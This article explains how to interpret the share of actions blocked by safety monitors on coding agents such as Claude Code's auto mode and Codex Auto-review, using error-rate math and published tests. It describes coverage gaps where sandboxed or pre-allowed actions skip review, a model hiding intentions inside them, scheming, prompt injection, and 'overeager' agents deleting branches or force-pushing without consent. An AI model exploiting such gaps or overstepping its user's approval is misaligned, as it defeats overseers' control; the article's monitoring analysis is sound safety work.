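# What the Share of Blocked Actions Reveals About a Monitored Autonomous System

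## What is counted when a monitor blocks an action

The block rate of a safety monitor is the number of actions it stops divided by the number of actions counted. The monitor, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a machine-learning model, reviews the actions an autonomous system proposes and either lets them run or stops them. An autonomous system here is one that works through a task in many steps without a person choosing each one. Operators can calculate the block rate from a log of the monitor's decisions alone, which is part of its appeal. They cite it as evidence that the monitor works or that the system behaves well, which are different claims.

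Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read and edit files, run commands and fetch web pages to achieve a user's goal. Each step is a "tool call". Two of the best-known agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both at first relied on a person as the monitor, and the agent stopped to ask that person for permission. In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and that many had stopped paying close attention to them. The post described a replacement, auto mode, in which a second model reviews the actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode.

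### One command through auto mode

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". In git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and remote branches sit on a server that colleagues may share. The agent searches the project for mentions of old branches, edits a file that lists them, and then writes a command to delete every remote branch whose name fits a pattern. The deletion comes from Anthropic's incident log, but the search and the edit are made up for illustration.

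The search never reaches the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Claude Code has a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and runs them immediately. The edit also skips the classifier because the file is inside the project directory, where the user can inspect and undo changes. User-written rules can also settle an action before any model reviews it.

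Deleting the branches takes a shell command, and shell commands go to the classifier unless a rule has already allowed or blocked them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker could plant instructions. A fast filter first gives a yes or no without reasoning, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter passes the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the same input goes to a slower stage, where the model reasons step by step before giving a verdict. Anthropic gives three reasons for blocking the deletion: the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

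The agent then receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. The session continues, so an agent that keeps attempting the same thing can add several blocks to the count. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

Even on this short route, more than one event could be counted as a block. The fast filter only flags actions, and many flagged actions are not blocked in the end. In Anthropic's own test, the filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full pipeline stopped 0.4%. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also refuses an action when a server-side check times out or returns a garbled result, because the action would otherwise run unreviewed. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the equivalent feature in Codex, separates timeouts from denials,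 and Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. A count of every refusal in a log will therefore mix judgements about actions with failed checks.

The count also depends on how the agent packages its steps, since ten steps can count as ten actions or as one. Auto mode's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action. In an option called Code Mode, the classifier checks the agent's code once, before it runs, and does not check the tool calls inside it separately.

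### Before the action or after it

Auto mode's classifier judges a command before it runs and can block it. Other monitors only flag actions, which may have finished long before anyone reads the flag. Some products, including auto mode, do both. When an agent in auto mode hands work to a subagent (a second agent that does part of the job), the classifier can refuse the handover. The classifier reviews the work again when it comes back, but a flag at that stage only adds a warning to the report.

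*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a comparable mix. A reviewer approves or denies risky requests in advance. Separately, security software raises an alert when Codex does something unusual on a machine, and an AI triage agent reviews the logs to help the security team distinguish expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that administrators of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, can retrieve event logs after the fact, but acknowledges that these are no substitute for live monitoring.

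If a monitor only flagged an action, an investigator can look at what the action did, but anyone auditing a blocked action has to judge what would have happened, because the action never took effect.

The number of blocks also depends on what happens after each one. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a classifier for test environments that, when triggered, blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a monitor records at most one block per task, while auto mode can record many because it lets the agent continue. The same agent would therefore produce different block rates under the two designs, even if it behaved the same way up to its first block.

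Flagging systems also often count larger units, such as whole conversations. OpenAI runs an internal monitor over its coding agents, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's whole run). Many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately attacking the system. The resulting rate is tiny, but it is a rate of flagged conversations, some of them staged, so it should not be compared with a rate of blocked commands.

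### Four outcomes

An action is either dangerous or harmless under the policy in force, and the monitor either blocks or allows it, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented and cover 1,000 reviewed actions.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 15 (caught) | 5 (missed) | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 10 (false alarm) | 970 (correctly allowed) | 980 |
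| **Total** | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

Every standard measure of a monitor is one number from this table divided by another.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | Blocked actions as a share of all actions counted | 25 / 1,000 = 2.5% |
| Base rate | Dangerous actions as a share of all actions | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks | 10 / 980 ≈ 1% |
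| False negative rate | Share of dangerous actions that the monitor allows | 5 / 20 = 25% |
| Recall | Share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Precision | Share of blocked actions that were in fact dangerous | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| Missed-danger rate | Dangerous actions allowed, as a share of all actions | 5 / 1,000 = 0.5% |

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. This monitor blocks only about 1% of harmless actions, but 40% of its blocks are false alarms because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones.

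A log of decisions contains only the bottom row, 25 blocked and 975 allowed. Someone has to examine the 25 blocked actions to learn the precision. Learning the false negative rate is a much bigger job, because someone has to find the five dangerous actions among the 975 allowed.

The rows also depend on a policy, which can change over time. In March 2026 Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions auto mode blocked by default. The current documentation lists pushes to any branch of the working repository, including the default branch, as allowed, with some exceptions for what the push contains. An agent that made the same pushes in both periods would have gone from dangerous to harmless in the table. The user's instructions can also change what is blocked. Under the current rules, a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, is normally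 blocked, but the user can allow it by naming the action and the branch.

Anthropic has also changed the reviewing model, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March to Claude Sonnet 5, the current default. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper that compares approval systems for coding agents, ran auto mode's rules on a different model, gpt-5.6-luna. A block rate for auto mode therefore applies to a particular policy, model and set of user settings.

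### The choice of denominator

OpenAI's figures for Auto-review show how much the choice of denominator alone can change a result. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits which files it can write to and whether it can reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. To act outside it, Codex must request an "escalation", which a separate agent approves or denies in Auto-review mode.

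*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports approval rates of 99.1% for escalated actions and 99.93% for all actions in OpenAI's internal use. The same reviewer therefore denied 0.9% of escalated actions and 0.07% of all actions. The second rate is lower because its denominator also includes actions that ran in the sandbox without review. Dividing 0.07 by 0.9 gives the share of actions that agents escalated, which is about 8%, or roughly 7% to 9% allowing for rounding in the published figures.

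The post also gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. One could correctly report that the reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed, that it denied 0.07% of all the agent's actions, or that it left the user to deal with 3 actions in 10,000.

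The monitor's coverage, the share of the system's actions that it receives, is 720 out of 10,000. The reviewer never received the other 9,280 actions, but the 0.07% figure makes it look as though it had considered and passed them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox in ways that Auto-review never receives. Auto mode has a similar gap by design. *Shall We Approve?* notes that file operations Claude Code already allows in the working directory skip the classifier.

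Coverage changes whenever someone changes the sandbox boundary. OpenAI advises users whose routine work keeps triggering reviews to widen the sandbox a little, for instance by adding a folder they intentionally use. Suppose that eliminated 360 of the 720 reviews, all of them for harmless actions. The reviewer would still deny 7 actions, but its denial rate would double to 1.9% even though the agent behaved exactly as before. A careless rule can lower the rate instead. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users had allowed every command starting with the word "python", which lets an agent run almost any code outside the sandbox without review. If dangerous commands run under that rule, the block rate falls even though the system has become less safe.

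Trębacz and colleagues measured the 99.1% acceptance rate on requests that users had approved, in a sample of internal sessions from March 2026. If the users were right to approve them, the remaining 0.9% is closer to a false positive rate than to a block rate for everything the agent might try. But users of such tools approve most of the requests they see, some without reading them, so their approval is weak evidence that a request was harmless.

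Another possible denominator is the session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one denial. Longer sessions have more chances to include a denial, so this share rises with session length even if the agent and the classifier stay the same.

### Two readings of the same number

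False alarms alone could produce the Gusto figure. If a monitor wrongly blocks one harmless action in 250, the rate Anthropic measured in March, and a session contains 25 actions of the kind measured, then nearly one session in ten will include a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Anthropic called the figure "evidence it's doing real work", which follows the first common reading of a block rate, that the monitor is catching danger. That may be true of Gusto, but Anthropic's post does not separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

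The other common reading is that the system rarely attempts anything dangerous, so the monitor seldom has anything to stop. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that no real conversation had triggered the highest severity level of OpenAI's internal monitor, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The agents may never have schemed, but a monitor that could not recognise scheming would have produced the same result.

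The block rate alone isn't enough to choose between these readings, because very different tables can have the same bottom row. Each of the following systems took 1,000 actions, of which its monitor blocked 25.

| | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, over-strict monitor | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| The earlier example | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Reckless agent, lax monitor | 25 | 75 | 0 |

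The block rate is 2.5% in every case. Reviewing the blocked actions is of limited help. For the reckless agent, the review would show that the monitor has perfect precision, but it would not reveal the monitor's 75 misses, which are all among the allowed actions.

In practice, people use other evidence to interpret the share of blocked actions. Anthropic reported that by August users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many were clicking through by reflex, though it granted that most prompts were probably for safe commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved an even larger share, 99.1%, but OpenAI counted this in its favor, listing it under usability. Both companies had other grounds for their view. The same Anthropic users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them, and Anthropic had also swapped a clearly dangerous command into testers' permission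 prompts to see who would approve it. OpenAI had run its reviewer on synthetic cases that it should deny.

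## How the block rate depends on error rates and the base rate

The four possible outcomes of a review lead directly to an equation for the block rate. Write p for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Dangerous actions make up a share p of everything the monitor reviews, and it blocks a fraction R of them, which adds pR to the block rate. The remaining share, 1 − p, is harmless, and the monitor wrongly blocks a fraction F of it, which adds (1 − p)F. Every block is either a catch or a false alarm, so the block rate B is

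B = pR + (1 − p)F

In the example of 1,000 actions, p was 2%, R was 75% and F was about 1.02%. The equation gives 1.5% + 1.0% = 2.5%, which matches the 25 blocks.

The same equation can be written as B = F + p(R − F). If a system never attempts anything dangerous, p is 0 and the block rate is still F. Dangerous actions raise the block rate above F as long as the monitor is more likely to block a dangerous action than a harmless one.

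### Three unknowns and one observation

An operator who knows only B can't solve for p, R and F, because many combinations produce the same B. The most important number for safety is usually the missed-danger rate, p(1 − R), and B hardly restricts it. The monitor allowed a share 1 − B of the actions, so the missed-danger rate can be anywhere from 0, if all of those actions were harmless, to 1 − B, if they were all dangerous. With a block rate of 0.5%, that range is 0 to 99.5%. The top of the range is implausible for a working coding agent, but ruling it out requires other knowledge about the agent.

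The ambiguity is still large with much more ordinary numbers. The two invented systems below each took a million actions and had 5,000 of them blocked.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous, blocked | 90 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous, missed | 10 | 5,500 |
| Harmless, blocked | 4,910 | 500 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 0.49% | 0.05% |
| Precision | 1.8% | 90% |
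| Missed-danger rate | 0.001% | 0.55% |

The monitor in case B lets through 550 times as many dangerous actions as the monitor in case A. Yet anyone who judged the two by reading their blocked actions would probably prefer the monitor in case B, since nine in ten of its blocks were correct, while 98% of the blocks in case A were mistakes. The users in case A would have good reason to complain.

Together, precision and recall (R) give the number of dangerous actions missed. Multiplying the number of blocks by precision gives the dangerous actions caught, and multiplying that by (1 − R)/R gives the dangerous actions missed. For case B, that is 5,000 × 0.9 × 0.55/0.45 = 5,500 missed actions. But R can't be estimated from the blocked actions alone.

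In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), engineers at Uber, make the same point about the company's own monitor, which screens what users ask Uber's customer-facing agents and what the agents reply. Uber tracks the block rate for each agent to pick out cases worth investigating. But the engineers caution that block rates are not estimates of the false positive or false negative rate, and that estimating those rates requires examples with known labels or independently judged samples.

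### The base-rate fallacy

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests of auto mode, F was 0.4% and R was 83%, though R was measured on a small set of dangerous actions. If we take these rates as known, the equation gives the following results for three possible base rates.

| Base rate (p) | Block rate (B) | Precision | Missed dangerous actions per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.41% | 2% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 17% | 170 |
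| 1% | 1.23% | 68% | 1,700 |

The agent is ten times as dangerous in the second row as in the first, but the block rate rises from 0.41% to 0.48%, a change an operator could easily attribute to noise. The agent is a hundred times as dangerous in the last row as in the first, but the block rate only triples.

The block rate is also a poor guide to recall when dangerous actions are rare. The monitor in the middle row catches 83% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.48% of all actions. A monitor with the same false positive rate that caught no dangerous actions would still block 0.40%.

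The precision column surprises most people because they tend to judge what an alarm means from the alarm's accuracy and forget how rare the danger was, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. For example, a monitor that catches five in six dangerous actions and wrongly stops one in 250 harmless ones sounds accurate, but if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about 98% of its blocks are false alarms.

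*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the standard account of the base-rate fallacy in computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

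Axelsson then applies the same reasoning to an intrusion detection system, software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagines a small site that has a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in about ten records. Treating ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so the base rate is 0.002%.

At that base rate, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day. Even if the detector catches both intrusions, only two-thirds of its alarms are correct. With a more realistic recall of 70%, that share falls to 58%. If the false positive rate is one in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms are correct. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

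He concluded that one should compare false alarms with the expected number of detected intrusions, not with the much larger number of harmless events. Several detectors whose published results he reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed. A few came close to that limit, though he doubted how well the results would carry over to real networks. He acknowledged that his base rate was also an assumption, because he had no good figures on how often real intrusions occurred.

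Axelsson also calculated the probability that an event without an alarm is harmless. It is close to 100% whatever the detector's recall, because nearly all events are harmless. At his imaginary site, it would be 99.998% for a detector that never raised an alarm. A claim that 99.9% of the actions a monitor allowed were safe would have the same problem. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the claim would be true even of a monitor that allowed everything.

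Low precision does less harm in auto mode than at Axelsson's site, because most denials go back to the agent rather than to a tired human. Anthropic estimates that a false alarm leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. An operator might therefore reasonably accept a monitor whose blocks are mostly mistakes, but can't then present the number of blocks as the number of dangers averted.

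### Estimating the base rate from the block rate

Epidemiologists face the same equation when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The share of people who test positive corresponds to the block rate, and the prevalence of the disease corresponds to the base rate. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave a correction. Subtracting F from both sides of B = F + p(R − F) and dividing by R − F gives

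p = (B − F) / (R − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Once an operator has p, they can calculate the missed-danger rate as p(1 − R). If R equals F, the denominator is zero and p cannot be estimated, because the monitor blocks the same share of actions however many are dangerous.

Because the estimate depends on a small difference between B and F, a slight change in F can alter it greatly. Take a block rate of 0.5% and a recall of 83%. If the false positive rate F is 0.40%, the estimated base rate is 0.12%, or one dangerous action in about 830. If F is 0.09 percentage points higher, at 0.49%, the estimate falls to 0.012% and the system looks ten times safer. At an F of 0.51%, the estimate is negative.

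A base rate can't be negative, so such a result means the inputs are inconsistent. With an F of 0.51%, a batch of only harmless actions should produce a block rate of 0.51%, but the operator saw 0.5%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that impossible estimates can arise when the error rates come from a population unlike the one under study. Chance can also produce them, especially when B and F are close. In either case, the operator can still learn about F from the block rate, because a monitor that does better than chance can't have a long-run false positive rate above its block rate.

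An example in the same paper shows how much an error in F matters. Edwards and colleagues looked at a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. They took the test's error rates from a separate study, in which it detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 women without HIV. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the estimate is compatible with zero and with a prevalence well above the uncorrected 5.3%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 women.

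Monitors have larger test sets, but they also have much lower base rates. Suppose a company runs its monitor on 10,000 harmless actions, the size of Anthropic's test on real traffic, and gets 40 false alarms. F is then 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28% to 0.52%. If the block rate is 0.5%, the estimated base rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.27%. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the 0.12% estimate, the company would need to test about 400,000 harmless actions, and someone would have to confirm that they were harmless.

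An error in R changes the estimated missed-danger rate more than the estimated base rate. With B at 0.5% and F at 0.40%, a recall of 83% implies about 200 missed dangerous actions per million. If recall on the dangerous actions that actually occur is only 45%, the same block rate implies about 1,200, and at 10% it implies about 9,400. If the company measured recall on a test set of easy cases, it would therefore badly underestimate its misses, even if it had measured F perfectly.

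All of the inputs must also be measured under the same policy about what counts as dangerous. Pal and colleagues measured how much this matters using a benchmark that included mixed requests, which combine a legitimate request with an improper one, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to leak data. The monitor blocked 92% of them. Its false positive rate was 3.6% when the engineers labelled mixed requests as ones it should block, and 17.1% when they labelled them as ones it should approve. The monitor's decisions were the same in both cases, so its block rate was too. Combining F from one labelling with R from the other would therefore give a base rate that is wrong under either policy.

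### Rates per session

Axelsson left open how much activity should count as one event, which he called the unit of analysis problem. His site had two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. If he had counted each day as one event, the base rate would have been 100%, because every day included an intrusion. The choice of unit similarly affects block rates that companies report by session.

If each review independently has a probability B of ending in a block, the chance that a session of n reviews has no blocks is (1 − B)ⁿ, so the share of sessions with at least one block is 1 − (1 − B)ⁿ. If every action is harmless, B equals F. When F is 0.4%, that share is about 4% for sessions of 10 reviews, 18% for 50 and 33% for 100.

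Gusto's 10% is a rate of this kind. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post about companies that use auto mode, says the figure comes from Gusto's own analysis of session transcripts. Alongside the "real work" claim, both the post and Anthropic's announcement of the new default say that the classifier doesn't get in the way of legitimate tasks.

False alarms alone would account for Gusto's 10% figure if each session had about 26 reviews, the value of n that solves 1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ = 10%.

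Anthropic's posts don't give the number of reviews in a Gusto session, but 26 is plausible given data from elsewhere. Shell commands are the main kind of action that auto mode sends to its classifier, so the number of shell calls per session is a rough guide. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of logs from coding agents on GitHub, contains an average of 45.6 tool calls per session, 37.4% of them shell calls, or about 17. Nearly all of those sessions used GitHub's Copilot agent. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers real users' sessions with coding agents, shell commands made up more than 45% of tool calls. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on video-game logic, reports an average of 51.8 tool calls per session for Claude Opus 5, 51% of them shell calls, or about 26. The same calculation gives about 16 for Kimi K3 running in Claude Code.

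With 16 or 17 reviews per session, false alarms would appear in between 6% and 7% of sessions. The share could be higher, because Anthropic measured the 0.4% on its employees' tool calls without specifying whether these included calls that skip the classifier. If they did, the right n is the number of all tool calls, and at 45.6 per session, about 17% of sessions would have a false alarm. Gusto's 10% falls between these values, so it is about what one would expect if the agents had done nothing dangerous.

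The calculation makes several assumptions that may not hold at Gusto. It uses a false positive rate measured among Anthropic's staff with an older version of the classifier. It assumes all sessions are the same length, but real sessions vary, which lowers the share with a false alarm for a given average length. It also assumes errors are independent. An agent that is wrongly blocked may try something similar and be blocked again, which concentrates false alarms in fewer sessions. If false alarms always came in pairs, for example, a session would need about 53 reviews to have a 10% chance of a false alarm.

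So the figure doesn't show that false alarms caused the denials. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the denials he had seen made sense, including one that stopped an agent drifting from his request. His account is some evidence of correct denials, but it is one user's recollection rather than a count.

The second half of Anthropic's claim, that auto mode doesn't slow legitimate tasks, has better support. About 90% of sessions had no denials, so at most about 10% can have had a false one. If Gusto's sessions are long, the false positive rate per review must be even lower. With 100 reviews per session, for example, the block rate would be about 0.1% per review, and the false positive rate could hardly be higher than that. To support the first half of the claim, Gusto would need to count how many denials were correct.

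Rates per session are also hard to compare over time, because agents are working for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code was working autonomously for longer, and Vorwerck reports that with auto mode it runs nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, described a session that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

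### Changes over time

Rates per action avoid the problem of session length, but they can still rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety. The table below uses invented numbers. It starts from a base rate of 0.1%, a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.40%, which give a block rate of 0.48%. Each of the other rows shows one change that would raise the block rate to 0.60%. The last column gives the number of misses per million agent actions.

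| What changed | New values | Missed dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B = 0.48% | 170 |
| Behaviour: the agent attempts more dangerous actions | p = 0.24% | about 410 |
| Workload: harmless tasks look more suspicious | F = 0.52% | 170 |
| Threshold: the monitor blocks more readily | R = 90%, F = 0.51% | 100 |
| Coverage: a fifth of actions, all harmless and never blocked, stop going to the monitor | 800,000 reviews | 170 |

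The same rise in the block rate accompanies more than twice as many misses in one row and fewer misses in another. In practice, the causes also occur together. When a team moves from writing documentation to managing servers, its agent has more opportunities to do damage, and the monitor sees more harmless commands that look alarming.

A threshold is the level of suspicion at which a monitor blocks an action. As Axelsson notes, lowering it catches more intrusions but also causes more false alarms, and a detector that raises an alarm on everything catches every intrusion. Auto mode's two stages give an idea of how much the threshold can change the block rate. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and the full pipeline missed 17%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the filter alone would block about 8.6% of all actions and miss 66 dangerous ones per million, while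 the full pipeline would block 0.48% and miss 170. The agent would behave identically in both cases and more of its dangerous actions would go through under the full pipeline, but an operator who saw only the drop in the block rate could easily think the agent had become much safer.

Technical limits can also raise the block rate. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's system rejects 2.1% of production prompts for exceeding a length limit, before the model reads them. They report a false-block rate below 1% in production. If an operator counted the length rejections as blocks, they would outnumber the false blocks, and the block rate would rise whenever users wrote longer prompts.

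One way to separate the causes of a change in the block rate is to hold some of them fixed. Uber first runs a new policy in "shadow mode", where it evaluates a sample of live traffic without affecting decisions, and then compares the results with those of the active policy. Both policies evaluate the same requests, so a difference between their results can't come from the agents or the users. To look for a change in the agent, an operator could instead run one frozen version of the monitor on actions from both periods. This removes the effect of the threshold, but removing the effect of the workload would also require the tasks to be the same.

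### When nothing happens

When a monitor or test records no events in n trials, the best single estimate of the event rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on it.

Let q be the true chance of the event in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, since a larger q would make the result even less likely. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

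q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 3/n. After 3,000 trials with no event, rates above 0.1% are hard to reconcile with the result. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 trials with no event.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.42% on the success rate. However, they consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each, and an agent that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If the repeats added no information, the effective number of trials would be 72 and the limit about 4%. The reasonable limit lies between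 the two and applies only to attacks like those in the test.

The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks hardly ever worked without it. Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09% for its latest models with the permission checks turned off. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 50%.

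For a monitor that has blocked nothing, the rule limits the block rate, not the base rate. If B is at most 3/n, then pR is at most 3/n, and the expected number of dangerous actions among the n is at most 3/R. That limit is about four if recall is 83%, and 300 if recall is 1%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor raised no real alert at its highest level in tens of millions of agent runs. If the runs are independent, the rate of such alerts is very probably below one in three million. But the number of agents that schemed could still be four or 300, depending on how well the monitor recognises scheming.

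## Tests with known answers

Testers can measure a monitor's error rates directly by giving it actions they already know to be dangerous or harmless. Because they choose how many of each to include, the share blocked in such a test cannot be used to estimate how often an agent attempts dangerous actions in real use.

A test needs harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, because a broken monitor can stop every dangerous action. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses cases in which the same operation, such as a refund, is lawful under some authorisations and forbidden under others. In one run, a small language model acting as the monitor let through none of 80 forbidden requests, but it had correctly denied only 22. Its answers to the other 58 were unreadable to the surrounding software, which runs nothing without a readable approval. The model also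 let through only 10 of 80 lawful requests. When the researchers forced its answers into a fixed format, it again stopped all 80 forbidden requests but let through 71 lawful ones. If every stopped request counts as a catch, recall was 100% in both runs, while the false positive rate fell from 88% to 11%.

Perfect recall also covers only the dangers in the test. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested rules that can stop an agent's change to a database if the data has changed since the agent last looked. The rules let through no unsafe changes on the hazards the researchers had declared in advance. A rule that reacted to any change in the data blocked every harmless case, a rule that compared version numbers blocked 80% of them, and a rule that checked the specific safety conditions blocked none. But the condition-checking rule missed all five hazards that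 the researchers added from outside its written conditions.

### Anthropic's March 2026 tests

The 83% recall and 0.4% false positive rate in the earlier calculations come from Anthropic's tests of auto mode on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' Claude Code sessions, of which auto mode blocked 0.4%. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user would approve. Auto mode missed 17% of these. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to places it should not go, of which auto mode missed 5.7%.

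The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on few cases. Nine misses out of 52 would give 17.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic data thefts is much narrower, about 4.4% to 7.3%.

The published rates may also be averages over repeated runs. Auto mode's fast filter missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions when Anthropic tested it alone, but three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. A language model can give different verdicts on the same input, so a tester might well run each case several times and average the results, though Anthropic doesn't mention doing so. Averaging would reduce the effect of this inconsistency, but the runs would still cover the same 52 actions, so the interval would remain about as wide.

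Anthropic found each of the 52 actions in a session where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and they may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter using this set, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier would treat this as consent to a force push that the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. It also tried changing the classifier's input. Adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made the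 classifier perform worse on the overeager set. Giving it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic describes the 10,000 tool calls behind the 0.4% only as real calls from its employees and doesn't say that anyone checked which of them were harmless. If nobody did, the 0.4% is only a block rate, which may include harmful calls that were blocked correctly.

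This matters a great deal for estimating the base rate, though it hardly matters to someone deciding whether auto mode would be annoying to use, because false alarms made up at most 0.4% of the calls either way. Suppose the 10,000 calls included 12 dangerous ones and the classifier caught ten of them. Then only 30 of its 40 blocks would be false alarms, and the false positive rate would be 0.3%. With a block rate of 0.5% and a recall of 83%, lowering the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.3% doubles the estimated base rate from 0.12% to 0.24%.

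### The trial with 1,053 testers

Auto mode replaced human approval, so its error rates are more informative when compared with people's. For a trial it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

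In Anthropic's comparison, the testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The figures from that comparison are enough to work out the full table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

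People also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of the planted commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each session had only one planted command, so this comparison is between different testers, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Still, the decline is what one would expect if people stop reading repetitive prompts.

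The 13.6% catch rate for dangerous commands is better evidence of habitual clicking than the 97% approval rate in production, which Anthropic also cites. Perfectly attentive users could also approve 97% of prompts if almost all of the prompts were safe. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. They would reject a dangerous command about once in every 7,400 prompts, which is about one of every 220 rejections. The other rejections would be of harmless commands, perhaps because the agent had misunderstood the task.

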